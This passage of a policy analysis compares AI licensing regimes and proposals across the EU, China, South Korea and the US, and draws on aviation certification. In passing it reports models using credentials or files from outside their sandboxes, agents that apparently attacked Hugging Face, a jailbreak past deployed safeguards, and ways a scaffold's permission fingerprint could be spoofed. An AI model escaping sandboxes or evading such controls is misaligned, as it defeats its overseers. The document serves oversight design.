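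China has fewer registered applications than filed models, even though one model can support many products. This is partly because the measures exempt businesses that do not offer generative AI to the public, and probably also because some companies fail to register. The July issue of Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, reports that the authorities had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products in the first phase of a campaign, though many of these may have broken content rules rather than failed to register. China has shown that a regulator can run a two-tier scheme with about 1,400 entries, but this is little evidence that one could run a scheme with 100,000.

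### US states regulate developers

US state laws on the most powerful models have a first tier but almost no second tier. CSIS finds that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties only on developers. A developer must assess whether its model could cause a catastrophe, take measures to prevent one, and publish a safety framework explaining how it does so. It must also report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York. California requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks, so a developer that ignores the limits it chose breaks the law.

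These laws address very large disasters, which they typically define as more than 50 or 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. A coding agent that deleted a company's customer records would fall far below that threshold. California's law also requires large developers to regularly send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, a use that rules on sales would not cover.

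Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, requires outside audits, while California and New York require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. Legislators in those two states considered requiring audits too, but dropped the idea. Of the three laws' requirements, the audit comes closest to an independent finding about a model, but a developer does not need a certificate to release the model.

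California added two laws on 9 September 2026. SB 813 sets up "independent verification organizations", private bodies that can assess both models and systems. The office of Senator McNerney, who sponsored the bill, says the scheme is voluntary and takes effect on 1 January. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

California will therefore have people who could certify a model or a configuration, but nobody has to hire them and no permission depends on their findings. A developer that does hire them will presumably choose and pay its own reviewers, so the standards for independence will matter a great deal, given what happened when Boeing's own employees reviewed the 737 MAX for the FAA.

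Proposals for a federal law range from rules like these to government approval before release.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 (Merits & Tree, *人工智能月刊*, January 2026). It too has two tiers. A company whose AI system took more than a set amount of computing to train must assess and reduce the system's risks and report the results to the government. Companies that offer "high-impact" AI, for uses such as health care, hiring and loans, must manage its risks and arrange for people to oversee it. A company can ask the ministry in charge whether its product counts as high-impact, but does not need the ministry's approval to sell it.

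### Configuration C under EU and Chinese rules

Suppose a business rents C, the unattended coding agent, from a software firm that calls M over the internet. C works on ordinary business software. The table lists the duties under each jurisdiction's AI rules. General laws, such as those on data protection and cybersecurity, also apply.

| Party | EU | China |
|---|---|---|
| M's developer | Documentation for the authorities and for the software firm; copyright policy; summary of training data; EU representative if based abroad; notice that M is over the threshold; testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports | If it offers M to the public and M could influence opinion: safety assessment, filing of the model and its algorithm, and labels on generated content |
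| Software firm | Support for staff training in AI; no prohibited uses; a notice to people who deal with the agent directly; machine-readable marking of output, if code counts as text | If it offers C to the public and C could influence opinion: registration, display of M's filing number, and labels; probably an algorithm filing too |
| Business running C | Support for staff training in AI; no prohibited uses | None under the generative AI measures if it uses C only internally |
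| Cloud host | None | None |

China also has an older, separate duty to file algorithms. 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a law firm's overview, that this duty can apply both to companies that offer generated content and to those that supply the technology behind it. A vendor might reasonably argue that a coding agent could not influence public opinion, though this is debatable.

The business in the table opened the network connection and removed the approval step, which makes it the operator of C under the permissions test. Yet it has almost no duties in either jurisdiction. Its duties would have been the same if it had kept running B, the supervised version, because neither set of rules distinguishes between B and C for ordinary software.

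The EU rules would treat C differently in a high-risk use. Suppose that in 2028 a water company uses C each night to adjust the software that controls chlorine levels. C would probably be a safety component of critical infrastructure, since its failure could endanger people's health. If the software firm had sold C only for ordinary programming, the water company would become the provider as well as the deployer, because it changed C's purpose.

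As provider, the water company would have to:

- manage the risks, run a quality management system, and check any data used for training or testing
- write technical documentation and instructions, and make sure C keeps logs
- make C accurate, secure and open to human oversight
- assess C's compliance itself, sign a declaration, apply the CE mark and register C with its national authority
- monitor C in use, correct faults and report serious incidents.

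As deployer, it would also have to follow its own instructions, assign trained people to oversee C, keep the logs, tell its workers about C, and stop C if it became dangerous. A national authority would supervise all this even if M's developer had built C, because critical infrastructure is an exception to the AI Office's sole responsibility.

Human oversight is the duty most likely to rule out C. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use, to a degree that matches its risks and autonomy. An agent that changes chlorine controls with nobody watching would be hard to reconcile with that requirement. This EU rule can therefore limit autonomy, but it applies only to high-risk uses, and providers normally assess their own compliance.

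### Approval, disclosure and registration compared

| Jurisdiction | Model | System or application | Organisation using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Disclosure to authorities and to companies building on the model; notification above a computing threshold | Self-assessment and registration for most high-risk uses; outside approval for some biometric systems and products | Duties for high-risk uses; registration for public authorities only |
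| China | Filing before public launch, which works as an approval | Registration of public products that call a filed model | Nothing specific for internal use |
| California | Published safety framework and incident reports; voluntary outside assessment from 2027 | Voluntary outside assessment from 2027 | Nothing under these laws |
| New York | Published safety framework and incident reports | Nothing under this law | Nothing under this law |
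| Illinois | Published safety framework and compulsory outside audit | Nothing under this law | Nothing under this law |
| South Korea | Risk assessment reported to the government above a computing threshold | Risk management and human oversight for high-impact uses; no approval | Duties only if it offers AI products or services to others |

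## Proposals to approve frontier models before release

No US law requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. Since 2024, researchers, AI companies and politicians have proposed rules for frontier models, the most capable models at a given time. Most proposals cover only the first stage, approval of the model, and some would let a regulator examine a model but not refuse it. None would license each configuration, as Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificates would.

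### A certificate modelled on the FAA's

*Certified Safe* sets out the most detailed scheme. A new federal agency would follow each large model through five phases that match the way developers already work:

1. While planning the model, the developer reports how much computing it will use. Models above 10²⁶ operations enter the process.
2. Before training, the developer predicts the model's performance at set points and shows that its data centres are secure enough. The agency then authorises training.
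3. During training, the agency compares the predictions with test results, and can pause the work if the model is far more capable than expected. Meanwhile the two sides agree on safety requirements and on tests for each one.
4. After training, the developer runs the tests. The agency repeats a sample of them, preferably without saying in advance which ones.
5. After release, the developer and the agency keep testing the model with the newest elicitation methods, and the agency carries out inspections.

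A model that passes the fourth phase gets a "model deployment card", which lists the only ways the developer may legally deploy it. The card can require human oversight, outside monitoring or a means of shutting the model down, so a card for M could rule out unattended use such as configuration C. If M failed a requirement, its developer could ask for a narrower card instead of changing the model.

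The card also makes testing easier, because testers only need to use the elicitation methods that people could use in the planned setting. For example, they would have to try further training if the developer planned to publish the weights. But this helps only if the model is used within the card's conditions.

The card is the closest equivalent in these proposals to an operating limitation. However, the scheme deliberately regulates the model and not the systems that others build on it. If a business turned B into C, the agency would have no licence to withdraw and would depend on M's developer to notice and stop it.

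### Anthropic's framework and draft bill

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also takes the FAA as a model in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He argues that frontier models should have to pass technical tests and audits, and that the government should block or reverse the release of any that fail. He thinks aircraft, cars and drugs are the best comparison for now, but that the most powerful systems may soon be more like nuclear materials that could be used in weapons, and might then need stricter rules.

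Anthropic's detailed proposal, *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. It focuses on four risks: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

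Developers would test their models for these risks and publish the results, along with an overall risk report at least every six months. An independent evaluator would see the unredacted report, examine the most capable models and publish its own review. One option for enforcement would let a government agency act in any of four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required documents.
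- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The developer or the evaluator found that the models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on further releases until the developer fixes the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use.

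This is much weaker than a type certificate, because a developer could release M unless the agency intervened. The framework requires regular outside reviews, but not one for each release.

Because of the words "as deployed", the agency would consider M together with its developer's filters and monitoring, which are part of the configuration. This makes sense given how much the safeguards changed what users could do with Fable and Mythos. But the framework places no duties on a business that connects M to its own files and removes the approval step. Like the state laws, it covers only catastrophes, so it would also exclude most of the harm C is likely to do.

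Anthropic has since drafted a federal bill. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the company confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating the draft. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm summary, describes a narrow power to block models. It would apply only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Only the Department of Commerce could use the power, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.

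### OpenAI's evaluation without a veto

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2 June 2026) proposes eventually requiring the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, would assess each model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but could not approve or block the release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, then publish the findings and explain how it had responded to them.

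OpenAI argues that CAISI must first build up its expertise and should take on new responsibilities gradually. A critical public finding could still embarrass a developer into waiting. The deadline is the weaker part of the plan, because the developer could release the model without penalty if CAISI had too few staff to finish in time. Congress could therefore defeat the requirement by underfunding the agency.

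The blueprint includes one rule for users. Federal agencies could use a frontier system only after a recognised safety evaluation of the system as deployed. This is a limited form of second-stage control that binds only one operator, the government.

### Supervising the developer

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, focuses on how developers manage risk. Its proposal would cover developers that have begun training a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The government would set minimum standards for their published safety frameworks. Examiners would check that each framework met the standards and that the developer followed it, with a permanent oversight team modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.

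This resembles the FAA's examination of an airline's procedures, except that ARI would examine the model's developer. The blueprint also covers models that a developer uses only internally. In an emergency, senior officials could order an immediate halt to development or use. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

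Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates US stockbrokers under government supervision. FINRA oversees firms and sets exams for individual brokers, so a close copy could in principle license both developers and the businesses that run agents. An industry body might hire experts more easily than a federal agency, but its members would have an interest in lenient rules.

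### The June 2026 order and the export controls

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary arrangement for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government and the developer would choose together. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order says that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

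Ten days later, the Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the company shut off both models for every customer to ensure compliance. RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, links the order to Amazon's report of a jailbreak (a way past the safeguards) that gave access to Mythos 5. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's announcement on 30 June that the department had lifted the controls.

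If RANE's account is right, judging models "as deployed" has a weakness. An evaluator could find a model's safeguards adequate before release, and a single jailbreak could make that finding wrong soon afterwards.

OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared a wider launch in July and reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August without publishing it. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to licensing because developers had seen what happened to Anthropic.

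In one respect, the government's actions came closer to a second stage than most of the proposals did, because they restricted who could use a model. But the export controls depended on a user's nationality, regardless of what the user planned to do with the model, so they would have treated A, B and C alike.

### The September accord and Congress

In September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with Trump. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused on measures such as internal and external auditors, though the accord leaves room for later regulation.

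A draft Senate bill described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

Representative Pramila Jayapal released a framework for chartering AI companies on 1 October. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), an AI company worth at least $1 billion would need approval from Congress to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new federal authority. Charters would need renewal every ten years. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release.

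Jayapal's plan would require two approvals, one for the company and one for the system. But it does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a business that only ran C would need a charter.

Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects them to press for rules on frontier models but says divided government makes the scope and timing uncertain.

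### The proposals compared

| Proposal or measure | Object approved or examined | Who decides | Power to block | Conditions on use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | The model, before training and before release | A new federal agency | Yes, at both points | A deployment card that binds the developer |
| Anthropic's framework | The developer's models as deployed | An agency, possibly through a court | Optional, after a listed violation | Limits on access in extreme cases |
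| Anthropic's draft bill | Large developers and their models | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Only for near-term catastrophic risk | The judge could halt use |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The model and its safeguards, before release | The developer, after CAISI's evaluation | None | Federal agencies may use only evaluated systems |
| ARI's blueprint | The developer's safety practices | Government examiners, with court review of emergency orders | Yes, in an emergency | The developer's framework must say when to stop deployment |
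| Jayapal's charters | The company and its high-risk systems | Congress or a new authority | Yes | Regular safety certifications by executives |
| Executive Order 14409 | Models with advanced hacking abilities | The developer, which chooses whether to take part | None | The government helps choose early users |
| June export controls | Nothing in advance | Department of Commerce | Yes, for foreign nationals | The user's nationality |
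| September accord | Company safety, through auditors | The companies | None | None in the reported terms |

### Entry barriers, political favour and weak tests

Large developers can afford a long approval process more easily than new ones. *Certified Safe* acknowledges this and suggests that small firms may need subsidies. Anthropic and ARI instead exempt firms below a financial threshold, but they set it at very different levels. A start-up with little revenue that spent $200 million training a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would fall under ARI's rules but not Anthropic's. Anthropic's exemption would help the start-up compete, but its model could be as dangerous as a larger company's.

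Political favouritism is a more immediate concern after June. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. It warns that a president could hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's, or give one political party early access. It wants compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president.

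Other proposals also rely on courts and fixed criteria. Under one of Anthropic's options, the agency could act only on the listed violations and would have to treat models of equal capability alike. The government's restrictions on Fable and Mythos lasted 18 days; under ARI's 72-hour rule, it would have had to go to court by about 15 June to keep them. Anthropic still supports a power to block unsafe deployments, provided it comes through a "transparent, fair, clear" legal process, as EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes the company.

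The science of testing is the hardest problem. *Certified Safe* concedes that regulators would struggle to write a complete list of requirements, and developers to design tests for them. Anthropic says a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist. It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best at random, so that developers can't choose lenient ones. ARI would have the government do the examinations itself until there are enough qualified private firms.

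Even good evaluators could not rule out hidden abilities, so the result would depend heavily on who has to prove what. Suppose the tests leave real doubt about whether M can break into well-defended networks. Under *Certified Safe*, the developer has not met a requirement, so M stays off the market or gets a narrower card. Under Anthropic's draft bill, the developer can release M because the government has not shown a near-term catastrophic risk.

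## Where cheaply changed software breaks the comparison

Unlike a 777, Model M and the agents that run on it can be altered quickly, copied over the internet and used for many purposes. A two-stage scheme can adapt to most of the differences between aircraft and AI, but two of them permanently weaken it: nobody can recall published weights or work out M's limits from its design.

### A modified aircraft and an edited prompt

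Suppose an airline wants to fit satellite internet antennas to its 777s. The work means cutting holes in the fuselage, so someone must first obtain a supplemental type certificate, the FAA's approval of a major change to an existing design. The applicant has to show that the altered aircraft still meets the airworthiness standards, for example that the fuselage can still hold pressure. Negotiating the criteria can take a long time, as it can for new designs, and the certification bill before the U.S. Congress would improve that process for both. For illustration, suppose the project takes nine months and costs $500,000.

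The developer of B, the supervised coding agent, can add a database tool in half an hour, for about $50 in wages. A 40-hour review at the same hourly rate would cost $4,000, or 80 times as much as the change. The airline has to do much of its engineering whether or not the FAA reviews it, but B's operator could avoid almost all of the cost by skipping the review. The operator might also leave a badly worded safety instruction uncorrected to avoid another review.

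But software is also quick to test and restore. B's operator can run 1,000 test tasks overnight and return to the old version in seconds if they fail. So although a regulator can't approve every edit, it could let operators make most changes after automatic tests and review only those that extend the agent's reach or remove a human check. A tool's vendor could also get the equivalent of a supplemental certificate, which every operator of B could rely on.

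### Copies that nobody can recall

When the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, it knew which aircraft the order covered and who flew them. If M's weights fill one terabyte, anyone who has them can send a copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. The developer can later withdraw its own copy, but not copies that others hold.

A hosted model is easier to recall than an aircraft. In June, Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, and no aircraft maker could shut off its fleet remotely. Large models need expensive computers, so a ban on published weights would still stop many businesses and cloud hosts from running them, though not a determined criminal or a foreign government.

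Revising or revoking a certificate has little effect once a model's weights are published. A regulator would therefore have to treat publication as a separate, irreversible decision and require a larger safety margin than for a hosted model. It would also have to set security conditions, because a thief can publish weights that the developer meant to keep private.

### Behaviour that nobody can calculate

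An engineer who knows a wing's shape and materials can estimate where it will bend before anyone builds it. M's developer chose the training data and method, but nobody wrote the rules that M follows. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) identifies the same problem for AI on aircraft, where the usual methods rely on a designer being able to explain every aspect of the design.

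Aviation also relies on experience. The FAA counts engine shutdowns because theory cannot predict them all, and MCAS surprised people even though Boeing's engineers had designed it. But physics helps engineers judge which untested conditions resemble the tested ones, and nobody can reliably make that judgment about a scaffold that M has never run in.

This invalidates a certificate that M cannot do something in any configuration. A regulator could still issue the narrower, time-limited certificate described earlier and test B directly before licensing it.

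### A model without an intended use

Aviation regulators start by asking what a system is for. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants what task an AI system will support, what its operating limits are and what people should not use it for. M's developer could not usefully say what task M will support, since one customer might use it to write payroll software and another to plan holidays.

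B's operator could answer all three. B edits one repository, has no network access and must not merge its own changes. The lack of an intended use is therefore a good reason to have a second approval, but it limits the first approval to abilities that would be dangerous in many settings, such as breaking into networks. The full certified envelope can be set only once someone proposes a particular use.

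### Users who push against the limits

Pilots have a strong reason to stay within an aircraft's limits because they are usually aboard, but someone who gets M to attack a bank may face no danger. An attacker who faces no danger can also keep trying. If a safety filter lets through one harmful request in 10,000 and an attacker tries 10,000 independent versions, the chance that at least one works is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). The attacker can then reuse and share the successful version, so the original failure rate no longer describes the risk.

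An approval can take attackers into account, as nuclear regulation does. US nuclear power plants must be able to defend against an armed force whose general characteristics the NRC defines, including possible help from an insider. An AI regulator could similarly define the skills, budget and time of the attackers that M's safeguards must withstand. It would have to repeat the tests as attackers learned, and a hosting company would have to watch for accounts that kept probing the filter. Approval is still useful when people deliberately misuse a model, though it costs more and doesn't stay valid as long. Published weights are again the exception, because their users can remove the safeguards.

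### Use before approval

An aircraft maker needs the FAA's permission to fly an experimental design, and a test reactor needs an NRC licence. But an AI developer can use a new model on the company's own code as soon as training ends.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the evaluation group Apollo Research, calls this internal deployment and defines it as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. OpenAI, for example, had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it. The model that staff use may lack the public version's safeguards. It may also have access to the company's computers, its research and the code used to train later models. Developers have less commercial incentive to make such a system safe, because no customer sees it.

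Stix and colleagues acknowledge that very little is known about these internal arrangements, and much of their case is therefore about what could happen. The incidents of 2026 make that case more convincing, because the OpenAI agents that probably attacked Hugging Face were still being tested.

Other industries do control dangerous products before anyone sells them. Stix and colleagues give three examples from the United States:

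- A laboratory must register with the health department before it may even possess certain dangerous germs and toxins. It must submit plans for security, safe handling and incidents.
- A company that wants to try out a new chemical on a test market must persuade the Environmental Protection Agency that the trial is safe. It must state the maximum quantity and how many people may receive the chemical or be exposed to it.
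- A pesticide maker needs an experimental use permit to test an unregistered product, and has to supply the results of earlier tests.

The chemical rule would adapt well to M. A permit for internal use could limit how many staff use M, which tools it has and how much computing power it uses, and could forbid M from changing the software that monitors it.

Stix and colleagues recommend milder measures. The developer would test a system before internal use, and a board, possibly of outside experts, would decide whether to allow that use. Their proposal does not cover government intervention.

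A developer could fairly object that it has to use M to find out what M can do. Aviation has experimental permits because a maker cannot gather flight-test evidence without flying. According to Urban Air Mobility News, the FAA sees experimental aircraft as a good place to gain experience with AI without the level of assurance an airline would need. An AI regulator could add an experimental permit before the other two approvals. The permit would have to require isolation from outside networks, because a model connected to the internet can affect strangers, unlike an aircraft over an empty test range.

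### Models that last a year

The AP1000's first certification took nearly four years, and a developer might replace M within a year. Even a four-month review would take up a third of that time.

Regulators can save time by examining only what has changed since the last version, as the FAA did for much of the 737 MAX. This works less well for AI, because a model's behaviour can change a lot between versions with similar numbers. In Anthropic's sandbox tests, for example, Mythos 5.2 used passwords or files from outside the sandbox far less often than Mythos 5. The next large change could be for the worse. A regulator could therefore reuse its tests and its knowledge of the developer, but not its findings about the previous version.

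An AI regulator would have to start its review during training and finish within weeks. That is possible, but a quick review would find fewer problems, which is another reason to let certificates expire soon. If the regulator kept to aviation's timetable, models would be obsolete by the time it certified them.

### How aviation approves its own software

Airliners already depend on software that manufacturers can revise. The standard DO-178C, which the FAA and EASA accept, describes how developers can show that this software is safe enough. The amount of evidence depends on how severe the effects of a failure could be, from catastrophic to no effect on safety.

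An aircraft's software might sound a warning if the aircraft is below 1,000 feet with its wheels up. Engineers write down this requirement, trace it to particular lines of code and test it. They also measure which lines the tests have run. If no test has run the line that handles a broken altitude sensor, the engineers have either missed a test or found code that doesn't trace to any requirement.

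Engineers learn little from these checks when the program is a neural network, as M is. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore achieve 100 per cent coverage while revealing almost nothing. Engineers also cannot trace a requirement to particular weights.

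The FAA's roadmap separates two kinds of AI. A "learned" system stays fixed after training, while a "learning" system adapts during use. Engineers can test a learned system before approval and know that the same version will fly. Learning systems may get worse, "ultimately weakening their original safety profile", according to the agency, as quoted in Military Aerospace's *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*.

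The FAA's *New ATM Requirement* (2024), an outline of how to certify AI for air traffic management, takes a similar approach:

- It warns that repeatable tests may be possible only for "locked" systems.
- It suggests treating the trained parameters and the datasets as controlled items, so that engineers know exactly which version they have approved.
- It gives retrained systems, and approved systems moved to a new use, their own review path, which begins with an assessment of what has changed.

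M is a learned system, because its weights stay fixed between releases. C, the unattended agent, is harder to classify. If it saves notes each night and reads them the next, its behaviour can change while M's weights stay the same. A regulator that controlled only the weights would miss this change, so regulation would also have to limit what C can store, or test how much the notes can alter what C does.

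The roadmap also likens AI to a machine rather than a pilot. It says AI can perform autopilot functions but "cannot be a copilot", because responsibility belongs to people and companies. On this view, an AI regulator should license C's operator and not give M the equivalent of a pilot's licence.

### What the FAA and EASA have allowed

The FAA has learned mostly from individual projects. One of the first involved a Collins Aerospace program that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, using a small neural network in place of a slower calculation. The pilot decides whether to follow the advice, so a failure would have only minor effects. Collins described the network, its operating conditions and its training data to the FAA and provided test results. They then agreed on what evidence would show compliance. In their paper, Cofer, Bezzecchi and Fabre don't present the case as proof that AI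 is ready for critical work, even though Cofer works for Collins.

EASA started with general guidance. It initially excluded AI from the two most critical classes of software and accepted only systems trained in advance on labelled examples. It also asks developers for a bound on how a system will perform with new inputs. For a fixed system tested on n independent examples, a simple bound is

true error ≤ measured error + √(ln(1/δ) / 2n),

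where δ is the accepted chance that the bound is wrong. With 10,000 examples and δ = 5 per cent, the added term is about 1.2 percentage points. A system that made errors on 1 per cent of the test examples would have a true error rate of no more than about 2.2 per cent.

This holds only if later inputs come from the same population as the test examples. Collins can describe the altitudes, weights and weather its program will operate in. M's developer has no description of everything people will ask M to do, and attackers will look for inputs the tests don't cover.

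EASA has since moved towards binding rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. It planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*). In June 2026 EASA (2026) released draft guidance on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and on advanced automation, where the person may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August.

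An international standard has also taken a long time. The SAE International and EUROCAE committee for *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) began in 2019 and aimed to publish in June 2026, according to a committee presentation. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the first edition will leave out the two most critical classes because experts have not agreed on how to cover them. They also report that the FAA wants more emphasis on testing the finished system and less on how the developer made it.

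This supports the second approval more than the first. Aviation regulators accept easily changed software as long as someone controls the approved version and reviews important changes. EASA requires a new impact analysis if an approved network moves to different hardware or software. An AI regulator could apply the same controls to B.

But aviation regulators have made this work for AI mainly by keeping the task narrow and the consequences of failure small. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) notes that high safety standards were pushing some applicants back towards AI that follows explicit rules. None of these early approvals involved anything like M running unattended overnight with a set of tools. Aviation therefore doesn't prove that a regulator could certify M, since aviation regulators haven't claimed that much even for far simpler networks.

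### From B to C in one afternoon

Suppose an administrator at a small company is tired of waiting for developers to approve B's changes. The company rents M from a host, possibly M's developer. B has a general licence, and nobody tells the regulator about the following changes.

| Time | What happens | Which control could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 13:00 | The administrator deletes the instruction to wait for review | The host, if it compares B's instructions with the registered version |
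| 13:20 | He opens the network connection to every address | The permissions system, if this needs a second person's consent |
| 14:00 | He gives the agent's account the right to merge code | The permissions system |
| 14:15 | He turns off the rule that a developer must approve each merge | The permissions system, or the repository's log |
| 15:30 | He schedules an eight-hour run every night | The scheduling log |
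| 16:00 | The agent merges a small change as a trial | The repository's log, which shows no approver |
| 23:00 | The first overnight run begins | The host, which sees hours of work without a pause for approval |
| Perhaps years later | The regulator visits | An inspector |

The agent has become C by 14:15, but each earlier change could have had an innocent explanation. For instance, the administrator might have opened the network to download one package. The licence should therefore forbid open network access and unapproved merges individually, not just the full combination.

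Of the four controls, the permissions system is the best placed to prevent the change. It fails here if the administrator can approve his own request. Someone else must hold a second key, and in a small company that may have to be the scaffold's vendor or the host. The key could work like this:

1. When the company registers B, the scaffold computes a digital fingerprint of the permission settings. Changing even one setting produces a different fingerprint.
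2. The host stores the registered fingerprint.
3. Before each run, the scaffold computes the fingerprint again and sends it to the host.
4. If the two differ, the host refuses to run M until the company restores the settings or obtains a new licence.

The company could still reword most of B's instructions freely, because the fingerprint would cover only permissions. The third step is weak because a dishonest company could alter the scaffold to send the old fingerprint. The scaffold might also have no record of a network connection that the administrator had opened elsewhere. Running the scaffold on the vendor's computers would largely prevent the tampering, and regularly trying to reach a forbidden address would help detect such a connection.

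A log only records what has already happened, so its value depends on how soon someone reads it. In the earlier example, C let about ten harmful changes through in a year. If staff read the log every week, they would find the missing approver after about 0.2 harmful changes on average (10 / 52), much sooner than an inspector who might come once in twenty years. Weekly reading would help much less if C attacked another company over the open connection, because serious damage could occur on the first night.

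The host is the next best safeguard, since it can stop C without a site visit. But if the company ran published weights itself, no host could refuse a run, and the administrator would control the permissions and perhaps the log.
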